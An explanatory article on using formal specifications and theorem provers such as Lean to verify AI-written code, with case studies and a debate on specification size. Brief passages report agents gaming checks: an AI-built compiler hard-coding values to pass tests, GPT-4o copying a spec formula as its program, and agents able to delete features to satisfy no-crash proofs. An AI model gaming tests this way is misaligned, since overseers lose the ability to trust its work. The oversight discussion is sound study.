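# Formal definitions as specifications for AI-written code, and how they fail

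## Formal specifications, theorem provers and coding agents

A formal specification states what a program must do in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. "Find the largest number in the list" is an informal requirement. A formal version must specify what happens when the list is empty and whether the answer must be in the list. For decades, a small number of specialists have written formal specifications and proved that programs meet them, mostly for software where bugs can do serious damage, such as operating systems and cryptography.

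Coding agents have given formal specifications a new use. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code, runs tools and revises its work over many steps. A developer can give an agent a formal specification and have it write the program in Rust, Python or some other language, often with a proof that the program meets the specification. Developers hope this will let them read the specification instead of the program.

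### Definitions, theorems and proofs

Lean is both a programming language and a theorem prover, meaning a program in which people write definitions and theorems and a machine checks the proofs. Here is a small specification in Lean, with a program and a claim that connects them:

```lean
def IsLargest (m : Nat) (xs : List Nat) : Prop :=
  m ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m

def largest : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
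  | x :: rest => max x (largest rest)

theorem largest_correct (xs : List Nat) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    IsLargest (largest xs) xs := by
  sorry
```

The keyword `def` gives something a name. The first definition names a property: `m` is in the list `xs`, and no element exceeds `m`. `Prop` is Lean's type for statements, which can be true or false. The second definition names a program that Lean can run. Only the `theorem` connects the two definitions. It is the claim that for every non-empty list, the output of `largest` has the property `IsLargest`. The assumption `xs ≠ []` is a precondition, the part of a specification that defines the allowed inputs. The conclusion is the postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for an allowed input. Without the precondition the theorem would be false, because on an empty list the program returns 0, which is not in the list.

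The proof belongs after `:= by`. Here, `sorry` is a placeholder that lets the file compile with a warning while the proof is missing.

In Lean, a theorem's statement is a type and its proof is an object of that type, as *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's official textbook, explains. Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type, and any proof of a statement is as good as any other. Lean also processes the whole statement before it turns to the proof, so that changes to the proof don't accidentally change the statement, according to *Theorems*, a page of Lean's reference manual. A reviewer who trusts the checker can therefore read only the statement and skip the proof, which is everything after `:= by`.

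The reviewer still has to read the definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, contains a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove that version would fail and find the mistake. But if a statement is true but weaker than its author meant, trying to prove it won't reveal the mistake. Without `m ∈ xs ∧`, the theorem in the example above still holds for `largest`, but it would also hold for a function that returned the sum of the list.

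### What the proof checker guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if the kernel, a small part of the system, has checked it. People and agents build proofs with tactics, which are commands that automate steps of reasoning. Every tactic has to produce a complete proof object for the kernel to check, so, according to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the whole system.

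The kernel checks a proof relative to its axioms, and anyone can add an axiom with the keyword `axiom`, which declares a statement true without proof. The textbook chapter, for example, declares `False` as an axiom and derives 1 = 0 from it. `sorry` also relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which Lean's manual describes as able to prove anything. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem or its dependencies use. A finished proof should use no axioms beyond three standard ones.

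That is enough for an honest author, but Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in a category they call malicious, along with deliberately deceptive code. For these they recommend a tool named comparator. A trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the theorem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the untrusted party submits a solution. Comparator then checks that the statements match, including every definition they rely on, that the proofs use no forbidden axioms, and that each of the configured kernels accepts them. Its developers also list the problems it cannot catch, including human error in the challenge file.

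Kernels can have bugs too. A Lean (2026) release note from July describes one, found by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious program get a proof of `False` past the kernel, even under comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate flaw in nanoda. That release fixed the kernel bug, and the nanoda flaw had also just been fixed. Exploiting the bug took deliberate effort, so for ordinary engineering it seems a much smaller worry than a wrong definition, which is easy to write by accident.

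### Provers, verifiers and modelling languages

Lean is in the same family of theorem provers as Rocq and Isabelle. Their users can state almost anything that mathematics can express, but that generality means they have to supply the proofs.

Verifiers stay closer to ordinary programming. They check code against conditions that the programmer writes beside it. Verus does this for Rust, and Dafny is a language with its own verifier. Usually an automatic solver looks for the proof, and the programmer adds hints where it fails. Users then have to trust the solver too. A June 2026 slide deck from Lean's developers calls the body of code one must trust in Dafny "vast". Lean competes with Dafny, but the structural point is fair, because a solver that only returns a verdict leaves nothing for a small kernel to recheck. A tool like Verus has the advantage of working on the Rust source itself, so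 nobody has to maintain a second copy of the program in another language.

Engineers use the modelling languages TLA+ and Alloy to describe a design, often one in which several machines or processes act at the same time, and to check whether it can reach a bad state. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) associates both with temporal logic, a logic for statements about what always holds or eventually happens. The model is separate from the production program, which someone still has to write.

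The borders are not sharp. Velvet, for instance, is a Dafny-style verifier inside Lean.

### Intent, specification and running code

Whichever tool a team picks, what people want, what the specification requires, and what the running program does must all agree. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example of how easily they can differ. A language model asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 will typically return 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who meant "drop every number that appears more than once" wanted 1, 3, 4. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. A formal specification divides this gap into two, one between the user's intent and the specification and one between the specification and the program.

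The specification gap is the difference between what people want and what the formal specification requires. No theorem closes it, because what people want is in their heads. *The Proof*, by the Trustworthy Systems team behind the verified operating-system kernel seL4, says that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

The semantic gap, at the other end, is the difference between the formal model of a program and the program that runs. The theorem about `largest` concerns a Lean function on numbers of unlimited size. It doesn't apply to a compiled Rust function of the same name that uses 64-bit integers until someone shows that the two functions correspond. Even a proof about the actual source code relies on a model of the language and the machine.

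A proof leaves these gaps open, but it shows that the formal model meets the specification for every allowed input, which no amount of testing can do.

### Why agents changed the economics

seL4 shows what a proof was worth, and what it cost, when people wrote it by hand. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved in Isabelle that 8,700 lines of C matched an abstract specification, which took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since then, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code around it, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware.

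Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that verifying the seL4 kernel took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. Klein and colleagues attribute about nine of the project's 20 person-years to tools and libraries, so a second kernel would have taken less work. Kleppmann argues that when proofs take this much effort, the bugs in most software cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Language models change both sides of that comparison. They write proof scripts, a task that suits them because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the agent can try again. They also write more code than people can review.

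Proofs quickly became easy to produce. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, made the fullest case for building on this in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). When the essay appeared that February, Google and Microsoft were each reporting that AI generated 25 to 30 percent of their new code, and the share has grown since. De Moura starts with the limits of code review. Reviewers working at human speed missed Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL cryptographic library, for two years, and developers who accept an agent's changes unread review even less. De Moura thinks tests can't make up for this, because an agent can fit its code to any fixed set of them. The essay's example is a C compiler, written by AI agents,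 that hard-coded values to pass its test suite. A proof covers all inputs, so code that only handles the test cases would not pass. If AI also makes proofs easy to produce, writing the specification becomes the scarce skill.

The essay's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with little human guidance. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for inputs under one gibibyte. Claude chose this limit, which was not a requirement, because it was enough to finish the proof. Lean's June slides show a later version in which the caller sets the limit. Agents then optimised the code, rechecking the proof after each change. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the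 optimised code compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, although other libraries remained faster.

This is good evidence that the loop works in a favourable case. The program stays in Lean, so there is no need to connect it to a second language, and the requirement fits in a sentence. Even that short requirement is incomplete, because two functions that only copied their input would satisfy it without making the output any smaller.

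De Moura goes too far in writing that a proof "cannot be gamed". An agent can't fool a sound checker about whether code meets a specification, but it can write bad code that meets a weak specification. De Moura also argues that a proof of constant-time execution would catch a cryptographic routine whose running time leaks its key, but this too depends on the specification, which must require constant time, and on the model, which must represent time. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, as Trustworthy Systems acknowledges.

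### Short definitions as a form of human oversight

Some researchers see this as a general way to supervise AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark uses "vericoding" to describe a process in which a person writes the formal specification, an AI writes the code and the proof, and a small checker confirms the result. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) presents the approach as scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when AI output is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. A person reads the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and the machine checks the rest. Miranda's model case is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line but whose proof most people couldn't audit. When Anthropic formalised a proof, the code ran to 13 million lines, according to Xena.

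The simpler the requirement is compared with the code or proof that meets it, the more reading this saves. The saving is very large for Fermat's Last Theorem or a compression library. It is smaller for seL4, where Klein and colleagues put the abstract specification at one third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. In parts of mathematics, the definitions themselves are long. The Xena blog reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library. For an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter take up around 5,600 lines, and the blogger had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

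The proposal leaves less to study, but someone still has to study it, and people who skip this reading can be badly misled about what a proof covers. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it always did. Miranda calls a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all" and accepts that shallow reading remains a danger.

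Miranda doubts that an agent could do that part as well, because deciding what to ask depends on knowing what one wants, and people may not be able to outsource wanting. Part of the reasoning is a guess that machines without biological neurons may never know what a human wants. Miranda admits this is uncertain, and it seems the weakest part of the argument. Lahiri gives a stronger reason, which is that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct. However good agents become at drafting specifications and explaining them in plain language, their drafts are still proposals about what someone else wants, and that person has to accept or reject them.

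For software that affects many people, it may not be clear who that person is. De Moura raises the question for medical devices and voting systems, where a specification encodes values as well as logic. De Moura thinks that writing the specification formally and publishing it won't settle whose values it should encode, but will let outsiders see which ones the developers chose.

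## Writing software requirements as formal definitions

In a theorem prover, a requirement can be written as a function that computes the right answer, a relation between inputs and acceptable outputs, a theorem about the whole program, or a state machine with invariants. These forms differ in how much of the program's behavior they determine and in what an agent can do with them. Large projects often use more than one.

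A simple example is a search program that takes a number k and a list in ascending order. It should return the leftmost position of k, counting from zero, or report that k is absent. For k = 3 and the list 1, 3, 3, 7, it should return 1.

### A function that computes the answer

```lean
def firstIndex (k : Nat) : List Nat → Option Nat
  | [] => none
  | x :: rest =>
    if x = k then some 0
    else (firstIndex k rest).map (· + 1)
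```

`Option Nat` is Lean's type for a result that is either `some n`, where n is a natural number, or `none`. The function returns `none` for an empty list. Otherwise it compares the first element with k. If they differ, it searches the rest of the list and adds one to any position it finds.

A function used this way is a reference model. It is a simple executable version of the program, written in the theorem prover, that defines what the real program should return. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura recommends reference models as a shortcut. A person and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, then the AI writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent.

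A reference model fixes the output for every input, including inputs nobody cares about. `firstIndex` is defined on unsorted lists too, so an agent that had to match it everywhere couldn't use binary search, which relies on the order. To allow binary search, the developer has to add a precondition that limits the requirement to sorted lists. The agent can still choose anything that doesn't affect the output, such as the algorithm and the data structures.

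Because the model is executable, an agent can compare its code with it on any number of inputs before attempting a proof. Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application, has a reference model in Lean and a production version in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) includes the few lines of Lean code that make the final decision. They allow a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. The model's median decision time was 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust version.

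A reference model can also follow an existing document. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, against published standards. They copied the standards' pseudocode into Lean almost line by line, keeping its loops even where Lean has a neater way to write them, so that a reviewer can compare the two side by side. They also ran the Lean version on official test data to catch copying errors.

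Agents can copy a reference model instead of solving the problem. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, gives the example of a function that should return true if a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. When the specification was a formula that Lean could compute, GPT-4o pasted the formula in as its program, and the proof was trivial. To prevent this, *CLEVER* uses specifications written in a form that Lean can't evaluate. Copying defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but it matters less to a developer, since the copy is correct and the only loss is speed. Sometimes there is little else to write, because the requirement is the computation itself. Thakur and colleagues give the MD5 checksum as an example.

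### A relation between inputs and outputs

The same search task looks like this as a relation, where `search` stands for whatever function the implementer writes:

```lean
def IsFirstIndex (k : Nat) (xs : List Nat) : Option Nat → Prop
  | some i => xs[i]? = some k ∧ ∀ j < i, xs[j]? ≠ some k
  | none   => k ∉ xs

theorem search_correct (k : Nat) (xs : List Nat)
    (h : xs.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)) :
    IsFirstIndex k xs (search k xs) := by
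  sorry
```

The answer `some i` is correct if position i holds k and no earlier position does. The answer `none` is correct if k is not in the list. The assumption `h` is the precondition that the list is in ascending order.

This determines the answer as completely as the function did. Two different positions can't both qualify, because the later one would have a k before it, and `none` qualifies only when no position does. Lean's core library contains both forms. Its function `idxOf?` does the same thing as `firstIndex`, and the library includes a proof that it returns `some i` exactly when position i holds the value and no earlier position does.

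What the relation leaves free is the method. An implementer can search from the left and stop at the first k, or use a binary search like this one in Rust:

```rust
fn first_index(k: u64, xs: &[u64]) -> Option<usize> {
    let (mut lo, mut hi) = (0, xs.len());
    while lo < hi {
        let mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
        if xs[mid] < k { lo = mid + 1 } else { hi = mid }
    }
    if lo < xs.len() && xs[lo] == k { Some(lo) } else { None }
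}
```

On a million elements the loop runs about 20 times, while a search from the left may make a million comparisons. To prove the binary search correct, an agent would show that everything before `lo` is always smaller than k and everything from `hi` onwards is at least k. When the two meet, `lo` is the only place where the first k could be. That argument needs the list to be sorted, and the search from the left doesn't. (Tying Rust code to a Lean theorem is a separate problem.)

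A relation can also allow several correct outputs for the same input. Without the condition on earlier positions, any position of k would be correct. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* gives the example of database queries, which describe the wanted rows and let the database return them in any convenient order unless the query specifies one. Fixing the order unnecessarily would rule out some faster data structures.

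Whoever writes a specification therefore has to decide how much to leave open. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* treats a specification as a set of programs, and calls it sufficient if its author would be satisfied with any program in the set that someone wrote in good faith. The essay on SQL proposes a stricter test, in which a company imagines that its biggest competitor will write the program. The stricter test seems better for agents, since good faith is hard to check.

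Neither test is easy to apply to speed. In Lean, two functions that return the same output for every input are provably equal, so no theorem about a function alone can distinguish a fast version from a slow one. To require speed, a developer has to model the number of steps explicitly and bound it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes keeping such bounds in a separate cost specification, for example that a lookup takes at most 4·log₂(N) steps. Hints such as "use a B-tree" would go in a third place, where they guide the agent but no proof depends on them.

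An agent can't run a relation to get the answer, and a relation can require something that nobody knows how to guarantee. Thakur and colleagues encountered this second problem in a task about prime Fibonacci numbers. Nobody had proved that there are infinitely many, so nobody could prove that a program for finding the next one would always finish. A reference model at least shows that the requirement can be met.

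### Theorems about the whole program

`IsFirstIndex` describes one call to one function. Other requirements relate several functions, or several runs of the same function. The zlib theorem relates compression to decompression and places no constraint on the compressed format. One of Cedar's theorems relates separate runs by establishing that Cedar makes the same decision whatever order it evaluates the policies in.

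Theorems like these are easy to read one at a time, but it can be hard to see what they require together. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, illustrates a specification with list reversal. Reversing A followed by B should give the reverse of B followed by the reverse of A. A function that always returns the empty list also satisfies this theorem. Adding a second theorem, that reversing a one-element list leaves it unchanged, rules out every function except true reversal.

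Butcher's *Lean-ing into Software Engineering* works through a set of theorems that fully determines a function's output. The function splits a list into groups, starting a new group at each element that passes some test. For example, splitting 1, 2, 0, 3, 4, 0, 5 at the zeros gives [1, 2], [0, 3, 4] and [0, 5]. Joining the groups must give back the original list, and no group may be empty. Only the first element of a group may pass the test, and in every group after the first, that element must pass. These four conditions require a split before every passing element, except one at the very start of the list, and allow no other splits.

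Claude Code proved all four theorems for one implementation in around 160 lines. It took over 500 more lines to prove that the other implementations, five in all, return the same results. Each theorem is a separate goal, so an agent that gets stuck on one has a clue about which requirement its code violates. Proofs can be far longer than these. Pant puts the proof of the zlib theorem at 32,000 lines.

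Teams also prove theorems about their reference models. Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs in Cedar's validator, the part that checks policies for type errors, while modelling it and proving it sound. One bug could have made the validator run forever. For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues proved that a procedure in the ML-KEM encryption standard computes the mathematical transformation that the standard describes only informally. Such a proof can catch errors in the standard's pseudocode, which an exact transcription would copy.

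### State machines and invariants

A program that keeps data between calls, or a system of several machines, often has no single input and output to relate. Its specification describes a state and the steps that can change it. Lecture notes from MIT tell students to write down the state first, and then to name and specify the possible transitions. For a lock that only one machine may hold at a time, that could look like this:

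```lean
structure State where
  holders : List Nat

inductive Step : State → State → Prop
  | acquire (m : Nat) : Step ⟨[]⟩ ⟨[m]⟩
  | release (m : Nat) : Step ⟨[m]⟩ ⟨[]⟩

def Safe (s : State) : Prop := s.holders.length ≤ 1
```

A machine can acquire the lock when nobody holds it, and the holder can release it. `Safe` is an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Proving this means checking that `Safe` is true in the starting state, where nobody holds the lock, and that each kind of step keeps it true. The real system is correct if every sequence of steps it can take matches a sequence that the model allows.

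The implementer decides how the machines communicate and which of them gets the lock when several are waiting. The model also allows a system that never hands out the lock. To exclude such a system, the specification needs a fairness rule, under which any step that stays possible must eventually happen. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) lists a missing fairness rule among the mistakes that parsers and type checkers can't find.

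Agents can help find invariants. The property people care about is often too weak to prove directly, because knowing that it holds now isn't enough to show that it holds after the next step. The proof then needs auxiliary invariants, which describe the reachable states more closely. Veil, a verifier for distributed protocols built on Lean, produces either a proof or a sequence of steps that breaks the property. According to de Moura, Claude Code can work out most of the auxiliary invariants within minutes, but only for simpler protocols. A proof can cover any number of machines, while model checking automatically searches the states of a small instance. According to the MIT notes, Amazon got more from model checking than from proof, because most bugs show up in small examples.

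The form of a specification matters even for a single library, as SymCrypt's hashing code shows. The SHA-3 standard defines one computation from a complete input to a complete output, but SymCrypt lets callers supply input and collect output in pieces. Ho and colleagues added ghost state, data that exists only for the proof, to record every input and output byte. The proof failed for calls that requested more output starting partway through a 64-bit block, because the code overwrote bytes it had just written and left a gap. A single complete call never reaches that path, so a specification covering only complete calls would have missed the bug. The agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had independently found the same bug by differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results.

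### Who drafts, who comments and who implements

Pant, who leads formal-verification teams at AWS, sums up the usual division of labour as "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof". In the workflow Pant describes, a person either writes the definitions in Lean or writes requirements in English for an AI to translate. Someone then reviews the translation or tries it on concrete inputs. The agent writes the code, breaks the theorem into smaller claims and proves them only after this check. If the check came later, the agent might already have proved that its code meets the wrong requirement.

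The mmapped.blog essay *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* describes this as two loops with the agent in the middle. A person comments on the specification until it matches the intent, and a prover checks the code until it matches the specification. The blogger tried this with Claude Code on binary exponentiation, which computes powers quickly by repeated squaring. The prover was SPARK, which verifies a subset of Ada and keeps interfaces and their contracts in separate files from the code. The blogger could read SPARK but would have needed several hours to write a verified version by hand.

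For the first of the three requests, the contract was one line, which required the result to equal that of Ada's built-in power operator. The blogger then asked Claude to stop relying on that operator. Claude wrote a slow recursive `Power` function that exists only for the proof, and a contract that requires the fast function to match it, so the specification became a reference model. The last request was to make the code work for any associative operation with an identity element. Claude wrote those laws into the interface as procedures without bodies, whose contracts the prover assumes without proof. A reviewer would have to check that the laws hold for every new use. Subtraction, for example, is not associative, so the proof would be worthless for it.

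The work took about an hour, most of it spent waiting for the prover, and Claude needed more guidance than the blogger expected. Its first attempt ran to over 130 lines. Starting again and adding only what the prover required cut that to 50. Claude had also set the prover's limits so high that each run took several minutes. The blogger would review only the interface, about a quarter of the finished code, and skim the rest for cheating. This is one person's experience with a textbook algorithm whose specification is school algebra, but it suggests that someone who can read contracts doesn't need to be able to write proofs.

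Ho and colleagues use stricter rules for production cryptography. Agents help draft the formal standards, which experts review. An agent then writes a theorem statement for every Rust function and leaves the proofs empty. People review the main statements before the proof stage, which takes the most work, while a missing precondition is still easy to fix. During the proof stage, agents can't change specifications, axioms or code without human approval. Verifying one component of ML-KEM took about six months at the start of the project. Verifying a whole additional algorithm now takes about a week of agent time and a few days of human review, though both the tools and the agents improved in that time.

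Other people want fewer layers. A research note from zkSecurity describes a loop in which Claude Code writes RISC-V assembly and proves it correct in Lean, without any Rust or C. Hickey proposes that reviewers read only changes to the specifications of public interfaces, not the code, and that agents regenerate the code and proofs whenever needed. Hickey estimates that this would cut human review by more than 90 percent, but has not yet measured it.

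### Is a specification simpler than code?

All of these workflows assume that the specification is easier to work with than the program. Gabriella Gonzalez disputes this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), an essay on the blog Haskell for All. Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program must become code or something very like it.

The essay's example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for managing coding agents. It comes with an English specification that OpenAI invites people to give to an agent, which then builds the program. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code, including database fields written as lists, formulas for retry delays and pseudocode. Even so, when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on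 a request to create an empty repository.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification differs from a program as long as it also allows other programs. That is logically right, but a specification could differ from code and still be just as long. The essay on SQL makes a testable prediction that the difference in size will be greatest where programmers have worked hardest on performance, because the specification can leave all of that work out.

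On the search task, the difference in length is small. The relation takes three lines and the theorem's statement another three, while the binary search takes eight. A slower search from the left takes five, so if that is good enough, Gonzalez is right and the specification saves no reading. The relation saves more reading when the search gets more complicated, because it stays at three lines.

The answer is clearer for larger programs. A commenter on the forum Lobsters, where Gonzalez posted the essay as Gabriella439, counted the lines in Symphony. Disselkoen and colleagues report the counts for Cedar, and Ho and colleagues report those for the cryptographic algorithms.

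| Program | Lines of specification | Lines of code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES and AES-GCM | 205 | 3,194 | 15.6 |
| Cedar validator | 532 | 6,702 | 12.6 |
| SHA-3 and SHAKE | 140 | 1,741 | 12.4 |
| ML-KEM | 308 | 2,349 | 7.6 |
| Cedar evaluator and authoriser | 897 | 4,877 | 5.4 |
| Symphony (specification in English) | 3,388 | 16,063 | 4.7 |
| HPKE | 502 | 1,082 | 2.2 |
| HMAC and HKDF | 195 | 371 | 1.9 |

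In every row the specification is shorter than the code, even though most of these specifications are reference models, which ought to be the form closest to code. The ratios roughly fit the claim about performance, since the AES code relies heavily on special processor instructions, while HPKE mostly combines other algorithms. FrodoKEM, another algorithm in SymCrypt, fits less well because it has carefully tuned loops but a ratio of only 3.9.

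Some of the difference in size comes from specifying less. Disselkoen and colleagues describe the Lean models as ten times smaller than the Rust, but their Rust total includes a parser that has no Lean model. Without the parser, the Rust is about seven times the size of the Lean, and it still includes error messages and other features that the models omit. The SymCrypt counts leave out the theorem statements for the library's public functions, which a reviewer also has to read. Wayne, who writes about formal methods, says a high-level specification can be orders of magnitude smaller than the code, but this refers to partial specifications that each cover one concern.

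These programs also suit the method because a standards body or a small design team had already decided what they should do. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. The article gives no measurements, but the counts don't refute its claim, because none of the programs in the table is that kind of application.

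Gonzalez has a stronger case on effort than on length. Thakur and colleagues report that each specification in their benchmark of short programming exercises took an average of 25 minutes to write and 15 to review. A few took over an hour. Gonzalez concludes that people who want to save time are probably better off writing the code. One commenter on Lobsters disagreed, saying that although their code ended up shorter than its English specification, writing the specification still saved time by exposing bad ideas before anyone built them.

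Specifying and verifying code takes agents more time or computing power too. Hickey reports that in a test on five Rust components, asking an agent to specify and verify its own code raised the cost every time. The increase was less than 40 percent for three components, and the worst case cost 2.9 times as much. The test used one model, with three runs per condition. The agent wrote the specifications itself, so these figures don't include the human effort that Gonzalez is worried about.

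## Deriving a specification from existing tests or code

Writing a specification is easier when someone has already recorded the requirement in another form. Most established software comes with tests, and an old program that people depend on is a detailed record of what they expect. An agent or a tool can turn either one into a formal statement, much as Ho and colleagues did with published cryptographic standards. The developer then doesn't have to decide from scratch what the program should do, and a reviewer has something to compare the statement with. But errors and gaps in the tests or the old program usually carry over into the specification.

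### From fuzz tests to theorems

A fuzz test runs part of a library on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. The developer writes only a short entry point that passes the generated bytes to the library:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

This test has no expected output. It requires only that nothing goes wrong, whatever the bytes are. A fuzzer can try only some inputs, but the requirement already covers all of them, so it converts easily into a theorem. In Lean it might look like this:

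```lean
theorem parse_no_crash (input : List UInt8)
    (h : input.length < limit) :
    ExitsNormally (run binary input) := by
  sorry
```

Here `binary` is the compiled program and `run` is a formal model of the machine that executes it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project, run with the verification company Theorem, that derived specifications from existing fuzz tests and used Rocq rather than Lean. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's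 kernel checked them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction, and at about 180 million lines in total. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the statements they prove are short and follow a common pattern. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic, the work took a few weeks. That is far less than the 20 person-years for seL4, but seL4's proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes.

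According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This is good evidence that the conversion is worth the effort. The libraries' fuzz tests had already been checking the same requirement on a sample of inputs, so the gain came from covering every input.

It also avoids most arguments about intent, because people who know the library chose the entry points and almost everyone agrees that a parser shouldn't crash. But the requirement is weak, since a parser that misread every document without crashing would satisfy it. The guarantee also covers only code that the chosen entry points call and, as EconoTimes notes, does not establish that the libraries have no other bugs.

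Some fuzz tests also contain assertions, and a failed assertion counts as a failure. A test that compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that this matches the original input would therefore become a theorem much like the one for zlib. The strength of the theorem depends on what the test's author thought to assert.

The weakness matters more when an agent changes the code. An agent can stop a feature from crashing by deleting it, and a no-crash theorem can hold after that deletion just as it can after a proper repair. Someone still has to read Claude's patches or run the library's ordinary tests on them. According to EconoTimes, the materials Anthropic is publishing include proofs for targets that needed no changes, specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and previously unpublished trusted components. Anthropic has invited outsiders to check the work.

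### What the machine model leaves out

These theorems are about compiled machine code, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs, and nobody has to rewrite an old C library in a language with a verifier. They do depend on the model of the machine. EconoTimes describes the modelled program as a single-threaded static binary, meaning one file that contains all the library code it needs, running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. The model also includes the behaviour of Linux. OpenNET lists what the model leaves out, including multithreading problems, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware.

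RISC-V is a simple, open processor design, which makes it easier to model than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different instructions, so the RISC-V theorem doesn't apply to them. Many bugs come from the source code and would appear in both versions, so the theorem is still evidence that the x86 version is correct.

That restriction may not last. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on 64-bit x86, including glibc, the standard C library that most Linux programs use. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe it is the first published proof of its kind. Leip says the aim is a reusable workflow that combines frontier models with expert guidance. So far the x86 work covers one program, compared with 239 entry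 points on RISC-V.

The Anthropic project also tried richer specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. Unlike the theorem about the Lean version of zlib, RFC 1950 also defines the compressed format, so that other programs can read the data.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, in Rust, with a Verus proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no official formal semantics, so the project needed a formal description of how CPython behaves, and that description could be wrong. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases and differed in about 850. According to OpenNET, these were known edge cases. If the proof covers the whole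 interpreter, such a difference suggests an error in the formal description, because the Rust code has been proved to match it.

### Property tests

Many Python projects have property-based tests, which say more than a fuzz test usually does. The developer states a property of the output, and a testing library generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. Suppose `chunks` cuts a list into pieces of length n:

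```python
@given(lists(integers()), integers(min_value=1))
def test_chunks(xs, n):
    assert sum(chunks(xs, n), []) == xs
```

In Python, `sum` with an empty list as its starting value joins lists together. The test therefore requires that joining the pieces gives back the original. A Lean version replaces the generated inputs with variables that can take any value:

```lean
theorem chunks_join (xs : List Int) (n : Nat) (h : 1 ≤ n) :
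    (chunks xs n).flatten = xs := by
  sorry
```

The restriction on generated inputs, `min_value=1`, has become the precondition `h`. That is probably right here, because pieces of length zero make no sense. But developers sometimes restrict a generator to avoid inputs that trigger a bug nobody has fixed. Translating such a test would turn the workaround into a precondition, and the bug would no longer violate the specification.

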